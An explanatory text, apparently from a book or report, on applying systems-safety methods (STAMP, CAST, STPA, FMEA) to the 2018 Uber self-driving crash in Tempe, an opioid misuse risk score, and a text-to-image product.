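The first two terms give the distance covered while the brakes build to full force, and the last gives the distance covered at full braking from the 15.1 metres per second that remain. The car was 42 metres away about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then its sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds, and a correct prediction at any time in that period would have let it stop.

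The operator was looking down for most of this time, from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. The NTSB named the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

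### Eight methods applied to one crash

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, *Safety Science*, 2019) uses this crash to compare eight methods of accident analysis. The researchers wanted a method for a possible British agency that would investigate road collisions. The eight included CAST, FRAM, fault tree analysis (which works back from an accident through combinations of causes) and AcciMap (which places decisions and events at levels from government down to equipment and links them with arrows).

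Stanton and colleagues' CAST analysis had levels for the international context, federal and state government, industry associations, local government, Uber, and the car and its surroundings. At the international level, they found no standards for safe vehicle automation, and Volvo had allowed Uber to switch off the car's own emergency braking. Neither the federal nor the state government had rules for assessing the risk of tests. The local government had built a paved area on the median that looked like a crossing. Uber's training did not prevent operators from using phones, and nothing stopped its engineers from disabling the Volvo system. In the car, the software misclassified Herzberg and gave the operator no warning. They concluded that every level had failures, mostly of control rather than feedback.

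A fault tree of the same crash covered only the immediate factors, such as the operator's late reaction, the disabled brake and Herzberg's route, and some reasons for each. The CAST analysis added the missing standards and regulations. The AcciMap analysis included these too, and the permit dispute that had led Uber to move its testing from California to Arizona.

Stanton and colleagues ranked AcciMap first. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels of the road system, from equipment to government policy, and AcciMap met six of seven principles of accident causation, while CAST met five. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a report for the British motoring research charity the RAC Foundation, gives the detailed ratings. CAST scored well for its applicability to road accidents and its built-in classification of causes, but poorly for ease of use, time required and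 reliance on experts.

This ranking is useful to an agency that has to train investigators and pay for their time, but it is weaker evidence of which method finds the true causes. The levels and principles came from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's high score on the principles is perhaps no surprise. The ratings were also expert judgements, some made by the team itself after using all eight methods. For CAST, the team listed no evidence that different analysts would reach the same result or that the result would be correct.

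The team also had to work from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage. They wrote that Uber's software had requested emergency braking, which did not happen because engineers had disabled the Volvo system. The final report describes two separate safeguards. Uber's software held back its own braking, while the Volvo system, which could detect pedestrians by itself, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Stanton warned that the facts might change but thought this was unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. That is reasonable for a rating of ease of use, but the new facts change the control structure.

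### The control structure after the final report

The following table is a reconstruction from the NTSB's findings and does not reproduce Stanton and colleagues' diagram. It starts with the perception software, which supplies feedback, and moves up through the controllers.

| Part of the system | What it did or could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Perception software | Label and track objects | The past positions of any object whose label had changed |
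| Planning software | Steer and brake | A correct prediction of Herzberg's path |
| Operator | Take over at any time | Attention to the road, and any alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's supervisors | Correct, retrain or dismiss operators | Regular checks of video from inside the cars |
| Uber's management | Decide on software design, staffing and where to test | A safety department and a formal safety plan |
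| Arizona | Permit or suspend testing | An application that set out how Uber would manage the risks |
| Federal road safety regulator | Set vehicle safety standards | Compulsory safety reports, and a process for evaluating them |

Much of the right-hand column describes missing feedback, which Stanton and colleagues had thought less important than failures of control. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator, but managers seldom watched the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Arizona required a written statement only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside, so Uber, whose cars carried an operator, did not have to submit one.

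The structure also exposes a coordination problem between the software and the operator. Uber's software delayed braking for a second so that the operator could take over, but did not alert her when the delay began. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. An operator who followed this instruction might wait to see whether the car would brake while the software was delaying braking so that she could take over.

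Like any automatic emergency brake, Uber's software had to brake for a person but not for a false alarm, and it could not reliably tell the two apart, so Uber left the decision to the operator. In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one, because a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events and a smaller crew allowed more cars on the road. This left one person as the design's main safeguard in an emergency.

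Another safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking, was already off because Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible. The radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for braking commands so that both systems could run together.

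### What the analysis explains about the classifier

STAMP explains well how a wrong label became dangerous. The perception software gave the planner a false process model, in which Herzberg was stationary or moving along the next lane, and the planner acted correctly on that model. As in the chemical reactor accident, no sensor or system reported a failure.

However, STAMP best explains the parts of the software that were rules written by Uber's engineers. These rules erased an object's history when its label changed, gave unknown objects no goal, and delayed braking. An engineer can read and change such rules without understanding why the classifier chose "vehicle" or "bicycle". After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changes, so that predictions depend less on a correct label. An STPA analyst could have asked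 for this before the crash by considering what the planner would do if the label kept changing.

STAMP does not explain why the labels were wrong. According to the NTSB, the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. This explains the lack of a suitable predicted path better than it explains the label, since the NTSB also reports that the software could sometimes predict a mid-block crossing for someone it had consistently labelled as a pedestrian. The bicycle may have caused the wrong labels, or the training data may have included few people pushing bicycles at night. The NTSB's description of the software includes no training data or error rates that would show the cause. To find it, an engineer would have to run the classifier on altered versions of the scene, for example without the bicycle or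 in daylight, and compare the labels.

Uber tested a later version of the whole system in a simulation of the crash. The September 2018 software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This suggests that the changes would have prevented the crash, but the software differed in several ways, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from the classifier.

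### Whether the NTSB needed STAMP

Without using STAMP, the NTSB found failures at every level from the software to the federal government. It organised its analysis around Uber's safety culture and the four parts of a safety management system: policy, risk management, checks on whether the controls work, and training and communication. It found the discarded tracking history, the braking pause, the unwatched video and the weak state rules by examining records and interviewing people. A control diagram might have helped investigators decide where to look, but they would still have needed the records and interviews to establish these facts.

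The NTSB report differs most clearly from a CAST analysis in its statement of probable cause. The NTSB chose the operator's distraction, which is open to Leveson's criticism of investigations that stop at human error. A CAST analyst would not single out one cause, and would try to explain the distraction. The NTSB did explain it, though, as a typical effect of complacency that Uber had failed to control. CAST would probably have changed the statement of probable cause more than the recommendations, all six of which were to organisations: two to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

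STAMP might have been more useful before the crash. The pause, the missing alert and the smaller crew each had a reason, and the danger is easiest to see when all three appear in the same diagram. It is uncertain whether an analyst would have noticed it at the time, because everyone who has drawn the diagram since already knew about the crash.

### The problem of hindsight

This uncertainty underlies a serious objection to CAST. Every organisation has some missing feedback and some overworked controllers, and after an accident the investigator knows which gaps to look for. STAMP also defines accidents as the result of inadequate control, so the accident seems to prove that the control was inadequate. But Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents it had recorded during autonomous driving involved hitting a pedestrian. The day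 before the crash, a manager could have cited those figures as evidence that the system worked.

In her discussion of hindsight bias in *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson advises analysts to assume that people were trying to do a good job, and to ask why their actions made sense to them given their goals and what they knew. Stanton and colleagues note that CAST considers the context of decisions and has a category for flaws in people's mental models. An analyst following this advice for the Tempe crash would consider Uber's concern about false alarms, its belief that the tablet had simplified the operator's job, and the operator's own experience. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may well have taught her that the car could drive it without her.

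This reply guards against unfair blame, but it does not fully answer the objection. An analyst can understand why a decision seemed sensible and still exaggerate how much it contributed to the crash. The analyst can also check what evidence of each weakness existed beforehand. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the video. Operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this with moving dummies, yet its software assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could therefore have recognised both weaknesses before the crash.

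The evidence against the paved median is weaker. Tempe later replaced the paving with rocks, but records for the ten years before the crash listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch. The city had put up four signs telling people not to cross there, so someone had probably foreseen that they would try, but nothing in the accident record suggested the signs were not enough.

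## An opioid risk score analysed with STPA

In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a machine-learned score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The score was in daily use, and unlike the analyses of the Tempe crash, theirs had no single accident to explain. They wanted to know whether a method engineers had developed for aircraft and factories could also identify social and ethical harms, such as a doctor refusing to treat someone in pain because of their score.

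### Who produces the score and who uses it

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids and sedatives. In most states, pharmacists must report the controlled drugs they dispense, and doctors must check a patient's record before they prescribe. Jatho and colleagues searched state websites and press releases and could confirm that programmes in 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) add a risk score. Five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses require their pharmacists to use one.

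*Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the *California Law Review*, identifies Bamboo Health's NarxCare as the dominant product. NarxCare gives each patient several three-digit scores, including one for overdose risk, using a formula that is a trade secret. According to the article, the inputs include how many doctors have prescribed to the patient, how far the patient travels, how the patient pays, and any history of crime or sexual trauma. People without insurance often pay cash, and people in poor areas often live far from a clinic, so poverty can raise a patient's score even if the patient hasn't misused drugs.

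A doctor who sees the score may prescribe, refuse, reduce a dose or turn the patient away, and a pharmacist may decline to fill the prescription. Both have reasons to be cautious. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces federal drug laws, uses the databases to look for doctors who prescribe too much, and it can suspend their licence to prescribe controlled drugs. The Food and Drug Administration could legally regulate the scores as medical devices, but had not done so when the article appeared.

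Most of Jatho's team worked at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The team consisted of five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert, and did the analysis in two weeks. They had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so they worked from state user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal requirements, and research by people who had built similar models. The analysis describes a typical programme rather than any particular state's.

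### Losses and hazards

The team put patients first among the stakeholders, followed by doctors and pharmacists. It listed about 30 losses, drawing on an existing classification of the harms that algorithms cause, and then merged them into five categories:

1. Death, injury or disability, which includes untreated pain
2. Unequal benefits or harms between social groups
3. Social or economic injury, such as a damaged reputation or loss of privacy
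4. Damage to the quality of healthcare, which includes doctors who abandon patients
5. Coerced criminality or unsafe treatment, as when a patient who can't get a prescription buys drugs illegally

Wrongly denied treatment thus appears in at least three categories. The longer list also included doctors' licences and the cost of their liability insurance. The shorter list omits both, although fear of losing a licence is one of the main reasons a doctor might refuse a patient.

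The team then linked each hazard to the losses it could cause.

| Hazard | Loss categories linked to it |
|---|---|
| Over-prescribing | 2 |
| Under-prescribing | 3 |
| Score too high | 4 |
| Score too low | 2 |
| Leaked score | 5 |
| Problematic or biased data | 2 |
| Abandonment of the patient | 4 |
| Patient not given the most effective treatment | 4 |
| Patient gives up on the medical system | 3 |
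| Excessive false positives | 4 |
| Excessive false negatives | 2 |

Jatho and colleagues counted ten hazards, because they numbered the high and low scores 3A and 3B. The number of links from a hazard shows how many kinds of harm it can cause, not how severe the harms are. A score that is too low leads to only two kinds of harm, but one could well be a fatal overdose.

As in Continental's study of an automated car, the list of hazards includes causes. False positives, for example, are a property of the model, and they matter because of what doctors then do. Abandonment is listed as both a loss and a hazard. "Under-prescribing" is harder to define than a train door opening between stations, because doctors disagree about how much of an opioid a patient with chronic pain should have. An analyst could define it using a clinical guideline, but would then have to justify the guideline.

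### The score as a control action

The following table sets out who controls whom. It combines the team's description of the controllers with the legal background in *Dosing Discrimination*.

| Controller | Acts on | Control action |
|---|---|---|
| State government | Doctors and pharmacists | Requires them to consult the database or report to it |
| DEA | Doctors and pharmacists | Investigates them and can suspend licences |
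| Model developers | Scoring model | Choose its objective, data and features |
| Monitoring programme | Doctors | Tracks their prescribing and sends warning letters |
| Scoring model | Patients | Assigns a risk score |
| Doctor | Patients | Prescribes, refuses, reduces a dose or ends treatment |
| Pharmacist | Patients | Fills or refuses a prescription |

Jatho and colleagues modelled the scoring algorithm as a controller and the score as its control action, whereas the *STPA Handbook* would treat the score as feedback to the doctor. Their choice reflects the pressure a doctor may feel to follow the score. But they analysed only two of the seven main control loops they identified, patient care and data decisions. Their table for patient care has one row, for the score, and none for the doctor's decision to prescribe or the pharmacist's decision to fill a prescription, although these are the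 actions that directly help or harm the patient.

Four of the study's 13 unsafe control actions are in the score's row: the algorithm provides no score, provides one at all, or provides one that is too low or too high. When the algorithm provides no score, the doctor sees a zero, which is dangerous if the patient is susceptible to addiction. An engineer could safely treat a missing signal from the train doorway as an occupied doorway, but a missing risk score has no safe default, because a high number could lead a doctor to deny treatment and a low one could lead her to overlook a real danger. The display would have to show that no score exists.

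In the table's second entry, providing a score can lead to abandonment, poorer treatment and a patient who gives up on medicine, but the entry gives no context in which this happens. If providing a score is always hazardous, and withholding one is hazardous for a patient susceptible to addiction, then HP and HNP in Thomas's notation are both true for that patient and no specification can be safe. The team probably did not mean this, and adding a context such as "when the doctor does not know how often high scores are wrong" would remove the conflict and suggest a remedy.

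The other nine unsafe control actions belong to the developers, whom the team treated as controllers of the model's development. Their control actions are defining the problem, defining the objective function (the quantity that training tries to optimise), selecting data, selecting features and normalising the data. Using too many or too few features, for example, can lead to nine of the 11 hazards in the table. The team found STPA's questions about timing unhelpful here and replaced the question about duration with one about quantity.

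### Doctors who respond to being measured

Doctors, unlike a train door, change their behaviour when someone measures it. Jatho and colleagues recommend analysing control relationships of this kind in both directions, including how the people under control might influence the controller. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

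In the team's control structure, the programme tracks the average risk score of each doctor's patients and the average amount of opioids the doctor prescribes. For example, a doctor whose four patients have scores of 100, 150, 200 and 650 (invented figures) has an average of 275. If she stops seeing the fourth patient, her average falls to 150, although nobody's treatment has improved. By examining the loop from the doctor's side, the team identified abandonment of patients by doctors and refusals by pharmacists. The team was less sure how the programme monitors pharmacists and left this as an open question in its description of the controllers, though someone inside a state programme could probably have answered it quickly.

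### What the model optimises

States adopted risk scores largely to prevent overdoses and addiction, but Jatho and colleagues' main finding is that the model's objective is to reduce diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. The assumption is that less diversion will save lives. They argue that it could instead lead to more deaths, because a patient who loses legal treatment may turn to something more dangerous.

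In support, they note that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths rose. They claim only that these figures do not refute their argument, and the figures support no stronger claim. *Dosing Discrimination* attributes the record number of deaths in 2020 mainly to illicit drugs such as fentanyl. Deaths from illicit drugs could have risen because patients who were refused prescriptions bought them, or because the illegal supply became deadlier for people who never had a prescription. Distinguishing between these explanations would require following individual patients after a doctor reduced or stopped their opioids.

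It is also uncertain whether the model optimises for diversion. State manuals describe its key variables as predictive of accidental overdose death, and the vendor's product includes an overdose score. The team had no access to the training objective, so the vendor would have to confirm the mismatch. It is still useful to check for such a mismatch before building a model like this, and analysts using STPA would do so early because they must begin with the losses the system should prevent.

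A literature review could also have revealed the mismatch. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in their follow-up, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, that other researchers had already identified it, but reply that the earlier discovery took substantial research, whereas the first steps of STPA revealed it. However, the team had deliberately chosen a case in which others had already identified social and ethical risks, so hindsight somewhat weakens the comparison, as it does the analyses of the Tempe crash.

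### From a misleading score to a withheld prescription

Jatho and colleagues did not write out loss scenarios for the opioid score. They thought these followed logically from the unsafe control actions. Their tables and descriptions contain most of the parts of a loss scenario, and the following example connects them using an invented patient.

A woman takes an opioid for a painful bowel disease, and her dog takes a sedative for seizures. The pharmacy records both prescriptions under her name. The team lists pet prescriptions among the score's inputs, and the number of prescribers is reportedly one of the risk indicators. The vet counts as a second prescriber, so the woman's score rises, which is the unsafe control action "score too high".

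She then moves to another city and visits a new doctor. He sees her high score but not how the formula produced it, and wrongly concludes that she is collecting drugs from several doctors. Because of this false process model, he refuses to prescribe the opioid. In the handbook's form, the second unsafe control action is "the doctor does not prescribe the opioid when the patient needs it and is not misusing it". She may remain in pain, lose her job, or buy pills of unknown strength from a dealer.

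The woman could explain about the dog if she knew it had affected her score. But in the team's description, the algorithm uses only records that other people made, such as prescriptions, diagnoses and arrests, and her choices of doctor, pharmacy and payment method. The description includes no statement from her and no way for her to dispute an entry. Even if this doctor believes her, the pharmacist and the next doctor will see the same number unless someone corrects the record.

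The refusal could also make her score worse. If she finds another doctor who will prescribe, the database records another prescriber for her, and having to travel further or pay cash may count against her as well. No feedback reveals the original error, because a patient who never receives the opioid cannot show that she would have used it properly.

The doctor could withhold the prescription even if his process model of the patient is correct. He might accept her explanation but refuse her because he worries that her score will raise his average and bring a warning letter. Better information about the patient would not change his decision, so the two scenarios need different remedies.

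| Cause | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The dog's prescription counts as the woman's | The programme must exclude animals' prescriptions from their owners' scores |
| The doctor sees a number without reasons | The display must list the records that raised the score and state how often such scores are wrong |
| The patient cannot correct the record | The state must let patients see and dispute entries, and must pass corrections to every doctor and pharmacist |
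| The doctor fears for his own average | The state must not judge doctors by their patients' average score |

These requirements follow from the scenario, but the team did not propose them. The abstract of the 2022 paper promises work on "concrete design-level controls", but the paper only identifies unsafe control actions that could motivate such controls. Only the first requirement changes the score's inputs. A developer trying to improve the model's accuracy might not think of the others, which change what people see, what they can correct and what they have to fear.

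The last requirement would make it harder for a state to find doctors who prescribe recklessly, because average scores are one way to identify them. The team also lists over-prescribing as a hazard, so the analyst would have to propose another check, such as having other doctors review individual cases before the state sends a warning letter.

### What the follow-up added

The 2023 paper reprints the same tables for the opioid score but now counts 11 hazards. It also adds error rates from research by the economist Angela Kilby, who built models from similar data. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and this group included 37% of all the patients the score should have found.

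Among 100,000 patients, these rates would put 1,000 in the top group, of whom 110 need help and 890 do not. Those 110 are 37% of all the patients who need help, so the total is about 297 and the top group misses about 187. A doctor who treated everyone in the top group as a drug misuser would be wrong about eight times as often as right. The vendor's own model may be better or worse, but if it is similar, the display requirement in the table above would be one of the most valuable, because a doctor who knew these figures would have a reason to ask about the dog.

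Jatho and colleagues concluded that analysts should consider how often a system enters a hazardous state and arrange the rest of the system to compensate. This departs from STPA's usual worst-case approach, but it is sensible for a model that has measurable error rates and that a state applies to millions of people.

The paper's second case is facial recognition in police investigations. Four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. They concentrated on the developers' decisions, and their entries give more explanation than those for the opioid score. One unsafe control action is failing to define measures of success that include social and ethical effects. In their worked scenario, this failure leads to a wrongful arrest. The developers never measure the harm of accusing an innocent person, so an investigator receives results without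 enough warning of their flaws and trusts them too much. The software proposes someone who resembles the suspect, a witness unaware of the mistake confirms the match, and a judge issues a warrant.

Jatho and colleagues' claim that their analysis produces this kind of scenario "mechanically" is hard to accept. Their tables supply the developers' omission, the investigator's misplaced confidence and the wrongful warrant, but someone had to think of the lookalike and the mistaken witness. Jatho and colleagues also acknowledge that STPA depends much more on the participants' expertise than conventional safety analysis does, and that the sociologist's contribution helped with both cases. If the scenarios came mechanically from the method, it would matter much less who took part.

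### Whether another team would find the same hazards

Both papers describe STPA as repeatable, but neither tests this. Four people, including the lead researcher and the STPA expert, worked on both cases, so the second case is not an independent trial. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), some of the same researchers asked 30 industry practitioners for their first reactions to STPA, but those reactions can't show whether different analysts would get the same results.

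A simple test would be to give two separate teams the same manuals and compare their lists of hazards. The overlap would allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams had missed. If each team found ten hazards and five were on both lists, each would have found half of the other's hazards. This suggests that each found about half of all the hazards, for a total of about 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The true number would probably be higher, because people with similar training tend to notice the same things. The hardest part would be deciding whether "abandonment" on one list means the same as "refusal of care" on the other.

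Jatho and colleagues also did not test whether their findings had any effect. They report no discussions with a state programme or a vendor about the results, and no change to a score, a display or a rule. The study supports the claim that STPA can organise known harms of a risk score and connect them to particular decisions, but without evidence of an effect, it does not establish that patients are safer when a state uses STPA.

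### Other medical studies

The Stuttgart group behind the fully automated car study had also tried an extension of STPA in healthcare. Mindermann, Riedel and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Study of the Privacy Extension for System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA-Priv)*, analysed a smart glucose meter for children. In STPA-Priv, the analyst looks for privacy risks and derives constraints that prevent them. The team found complex risks from interactions between people and technology, and noted that analysts may need to repeat the steps as they learn more about the system. Their summary of the case mentions no learned component, but the study is an early example of STPA applied to a harm other than physical injury, five years before the opioid study.

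Research on the artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's glucose and adjusts the insulin dose, comes closer to machine learning. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou and Ahmed, 2021) describes a monitor that checks the device for early signs of danger. Engineers write the unsafe contexts as rules in a formal notation for signals that change over time, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the rules to each patient using data from real or simulated faults. For example, a rule might forbid more insulin when glucose is falling and already below a level fitted to the patient.

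This resembles an STPA unsafe control action, though the study's summary does not present the monitor as a product of STPA. Its fitted rules make the monitor partly a learned component, but an engineer can still read them. In simulations of two devices, the monitor scored up to 1.4 times as high as several simpler monitors on a measure of hazard prediction that combines missed hazards and false alarms. It prevented the hazard in 54% of cases. The opioid score is the only one of the three systems whose main source of danger is a learned model's output.

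In September 2025, Thomas, Kim and colleagues, including Leveson, published a much larger medical STPA, *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*. They studied the software that alerts doctors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs to problems such as drugs that interact badly. Unlike Jatho's team, they could interview people who worked with the system. The alerts they describe follow written rules rather than a trained model. The department has thousands of these rules and three or four people to manage them.

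In one scenario, a doctor overlooks a warning about a dangerous treatment because it looks the same as warnings about trivial matters. In another, a doctor ignores a correct alert after seeing many incorrect ones, and does not order a test. Both doctors trust the software too little, unlike the doctor who trusts it too much and refuses the dog's owner. The technical team usually learns that a rule is malfunctioning only when a clinician reports it, and the logs that could help diagnose the fault are available for only 30 days.

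Thomas and colleagues made five recommendations, the first of which was to give the rules a formal owner, who would monitor whether they help patients. They also found that staff document the reason for each rule when they approve it, but have no formal way to link that reason to the rule once it is in use. The department could fix this with better records, but a learned risk score has no written reason for each patient's score, so its owner would have to rely more on checking what happened to patients afterwards.

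## A text-to-image product analysed at three stages

A text-to-image model generates pictures from a written description, called a prompt. People often disagree about whether a picture is harmful, and an image that offends in an advertisement may serve a purpose in a political artwork. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied STPA and FMEA, both unaltered, to a product built around such a model. The six researchers, from McGill University and Google Research, were looking for social and ethical risks, as Jatho and colleagues were. Shalaleh Rismani, who led the analyses, had also led the interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*.

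### Artists, developers and a data card

The team held workshops with 15 artists from six countries who used text-to-image models professionally. The artists described how they worked, discussed possible harms using a list the researchers presented, and suggested improvements. The team also interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models, including software engineers and managers who coordinated releases. The researchers asked these interviewees not to reveal anything confidential, so the control diagrams show how a company might organise the work and may not match any real company.

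The team took details of the training data from the public data card for Parti, a model that Google described in 2022. A data card explains what a dataset contains and how its makers prepared it.

Rismani and colleagues divided the product's life into three stages and applied both methods to each, which made six analyses. Each analysis took Rismani 10 to 12 hours, or 60 to 72 hours in total, and three co-authors commented on drafts. These figures exclude the interviews, the workshops and the time needed to learn the methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone who already works in system safety can learn STPA within a few weeks.

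| Stage | What FMEA examined | Failure modes | What STPA examined | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Six filtering steps | 22 | Four of six control actions | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters | Three functions | 14 | Six control actions | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | Three of seven working steps | 11 | Three control actions | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | | 47 |

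The equal totals are probably a coincidence. Rismani and colleagues report "50+" hazards and failures, but the two lists have 94 entries in total, some of which overlap, and they don't say how many distinct problems there are. They also describe most of the lists as incomplete, so the numbers partly reflect how much one analyst could write in the time available.

All three STPAs began with the same six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The team derived these from what artists and developers said they valued, and did not consult people who might appear in a picture without their consent. A fake nude of a real woman harms her most of all, but the closest loss on the list is "reputation", which the team defined with artists and companies in mind.

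This is a serious omission, because an STPA analyst judges every later step by the losses. The FMEA has no list of losses, but it does mention sexual images made without consent. STPA would have allowed the team to add the woman's distress as a loss. *E-LENS* (2025), a study of how to check AI products against ethical requirements, also interprets STPA's losses broadly enough to include a loss of fairness.

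### Filtering the training data

Developers train image generators on huge numbers of captioned pictures. According to the data card, Parti's developers removed records that contained sensitive data, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, captions that did not match their pictures, or text that was mostly numbers. In the FMEA, Rismani and colleagues considered how each filter might fail by removing nothing, too little or too much, or by having some unintended effect. They judged that 12 of the 22 resulting failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, while the other 10 concerned performance.

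They scored the failures on scales from the car industry. A filter that removes no sensitive records received 10 for severity, 4 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 80. A filter that misses some sensitive records scored 315, and one that also removes harmless records scored 112. A team that prioritised fixes by these scores would therefore fix a filter that removes too much before one that removes nothing.

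That order is reasonable only if developers check the data before training and notice the missing filter, as the low detection score assumes. If a hurried team skipped the check, the detection score might rise from 2 to 10, which would make the total 400, the highest of the three. An FMEA analyst records the check as an existing safeguard, whereas an STPA analyst would ask when someone might fail to do it.

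The hazards in the STPA were training datasets that had poor-quality pairs of text and images, contained harmful content, or lacked diversity. The controllers were the automated filters, a "responsible ML team" that sets ethical and legal requirements, and a product team that builds the models and chooses the filters. The interviewees also described lawyers who advise on privacy and intellectual property, but the analysis did not include them as controllers, so it could not reveal a problem with late legal advice.

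Both methods identified a problem with the language filter. It is meant to remove captions that are not in English, but it may also remove captions with English words that are new or used mainly by particular social groups. Many new words come from marginalised groups. Removing a caption also removes its picture, so the generator may later handle these words badly. Artists who use them would then get worse results than other artists.

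Monitoring how much data a filter removes, one of the safeguards in the FMEA, would probably not reveal that the filter was removing captions with new words. If 500 captions in a million contained a new word (invented figures) and the filter removed them all, the dataset would shrink by only 0.05%. The product team would still believe that the filter removes only foreign text, which in STPA terms is a false process model. A useful requirement would be to test the filter on recent words from several communities before using it on a new dataset.

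Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem discussed publicly, and they did not test whether it occurs. An engineer with access to the filter could test this by writing pairs of captions that are identical except that one uses an established word and the other a new one, then comparing how often the filter removes each kind. Measuring how much the lost captions affect the pictures would take longer, because it requires training a model with and without them.

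Only the STPA identified the second problem, in which the responsible ML team delivers its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. This unsafe control action can lead to all three hazards. It follows directly from STPA's standard question about timing, which Jatho and colleagues had found unhelpful for developers' choices of data and features. Here the control action passes from one team to another before a launch, so "too late" has a clear meaning.

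The FMEA nearly identified the same problem. It gives a missing requirement as the reason a filter might remove no sensitive records, but the safeguard it lists is a check on the data. It does not specify who should have supplied the requirement, or by when. If the analyst had made "receive the filtering requirements" the first step of the process, FMEA would probably have identified the delay too. The result therefore shows that STPA directed the analyst's attention to the delay, but it does not prove that FMEA cannot find such problems.

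The 2023 study did not explain why the requirements might be late. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed the image generator again, using STPA alone, and added loss scenarios. In one, the responsible ML team has too many products to review at once. In another, the product team does not explain who will use the product until late in the process, so the responsible ML team has to guess what the filters should do. In a third, the company has no policy for writing such requirements, so the team has to improvise. The product team then goes ahead with default or outdated filters.

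These scenarios need different remedies, such as hiring more reviewers or requiring an earlier description of the intended users. A rule that training may not start until the requirements arrive would cover all the scenarios, but it could delay the launch. Someone with authority over both teams would have to enforce the rule, and the diagram shows nobody above them. Adding a management level, as in the analysis of the Tempe crash, would show who sets the launch date.

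### Combining the generator with filters

The finished product combines several models. In the version that Rismani and colleagues analysed, one classifier screens prompts for adult content, the generator makes 16 images for each accepted prompt, and another classifier screens the images. The 14 failure modes in the FMEA include slow generation and a prompt filter that works for English but not for Arabic written in Latin letters. The three published scores for the prompt filter are fairly high, at 245 or 294, partly because the only safeguard listed is the product team's monitoring of user feedback, which gives a poor detection score of 7.

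The STPA hazards at this stage are that the product creates an image that does not match the prompt, an unsafe image, or no image at all. The controllers are the two teams and the three models. All six control actions go from a team to a model. The teams set thresholds for the two filters, design new filters, adjust the generator's design and restrict what it can draw. Setting a threshold involves the same kind of trade-off as in pedestrian detection, since a threshold that is too strict blocks legitimate requests and one that is too lax allows unsafe requests.

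The analysis has no control action from the image filter to the picture, so it has no entry for the filter releasing an unsafe image, although filtering is the last step before the user sees the image. The FMEA does include this step, because screening the generated images is one of the three functions it covers. Jatho and colleagues similarly left the doctor's decision to prescribe out of their analysis of the opioid score.

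The most useful STPA finding at this stage is that the product team adjusts the generator without seeing the results from the image filter, which the responsible ML team designed. Rismani and colleagues suggest that this missing feedback might lead the product team to put the wrong restrictions on the generator.

Suppose the generator makes a million images, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and the filter stops 95% of those, so 50 reach users (all figures here are invented). The product team then retrains the generator to suit artists, and the number of unsafe images rises to 3,000. The filter still stops 95%, so 150 reach users. If one in 50 of these leads to a complaint, the team receives three complaints instead of one, and could easily dismiss the change as chance. The product team doesn't see the filter's records, which would show a rise from 950 blocked images to 2,850.

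A product team that does not know how much the filter already blocks may also restrict the generator too heavily, so that artists cannot make the pictures they want. The unsafe control actions in the study include such a restriction on shapes and colours.

The responsible ML team could be required to report the number and type of blocked images to the product team after every change to the generator. These figures would not include unsafe images the filter missed, so people would also have to review a sample of the images users received. Reviewing a sample of blocked images would show how often the filter was too strict.

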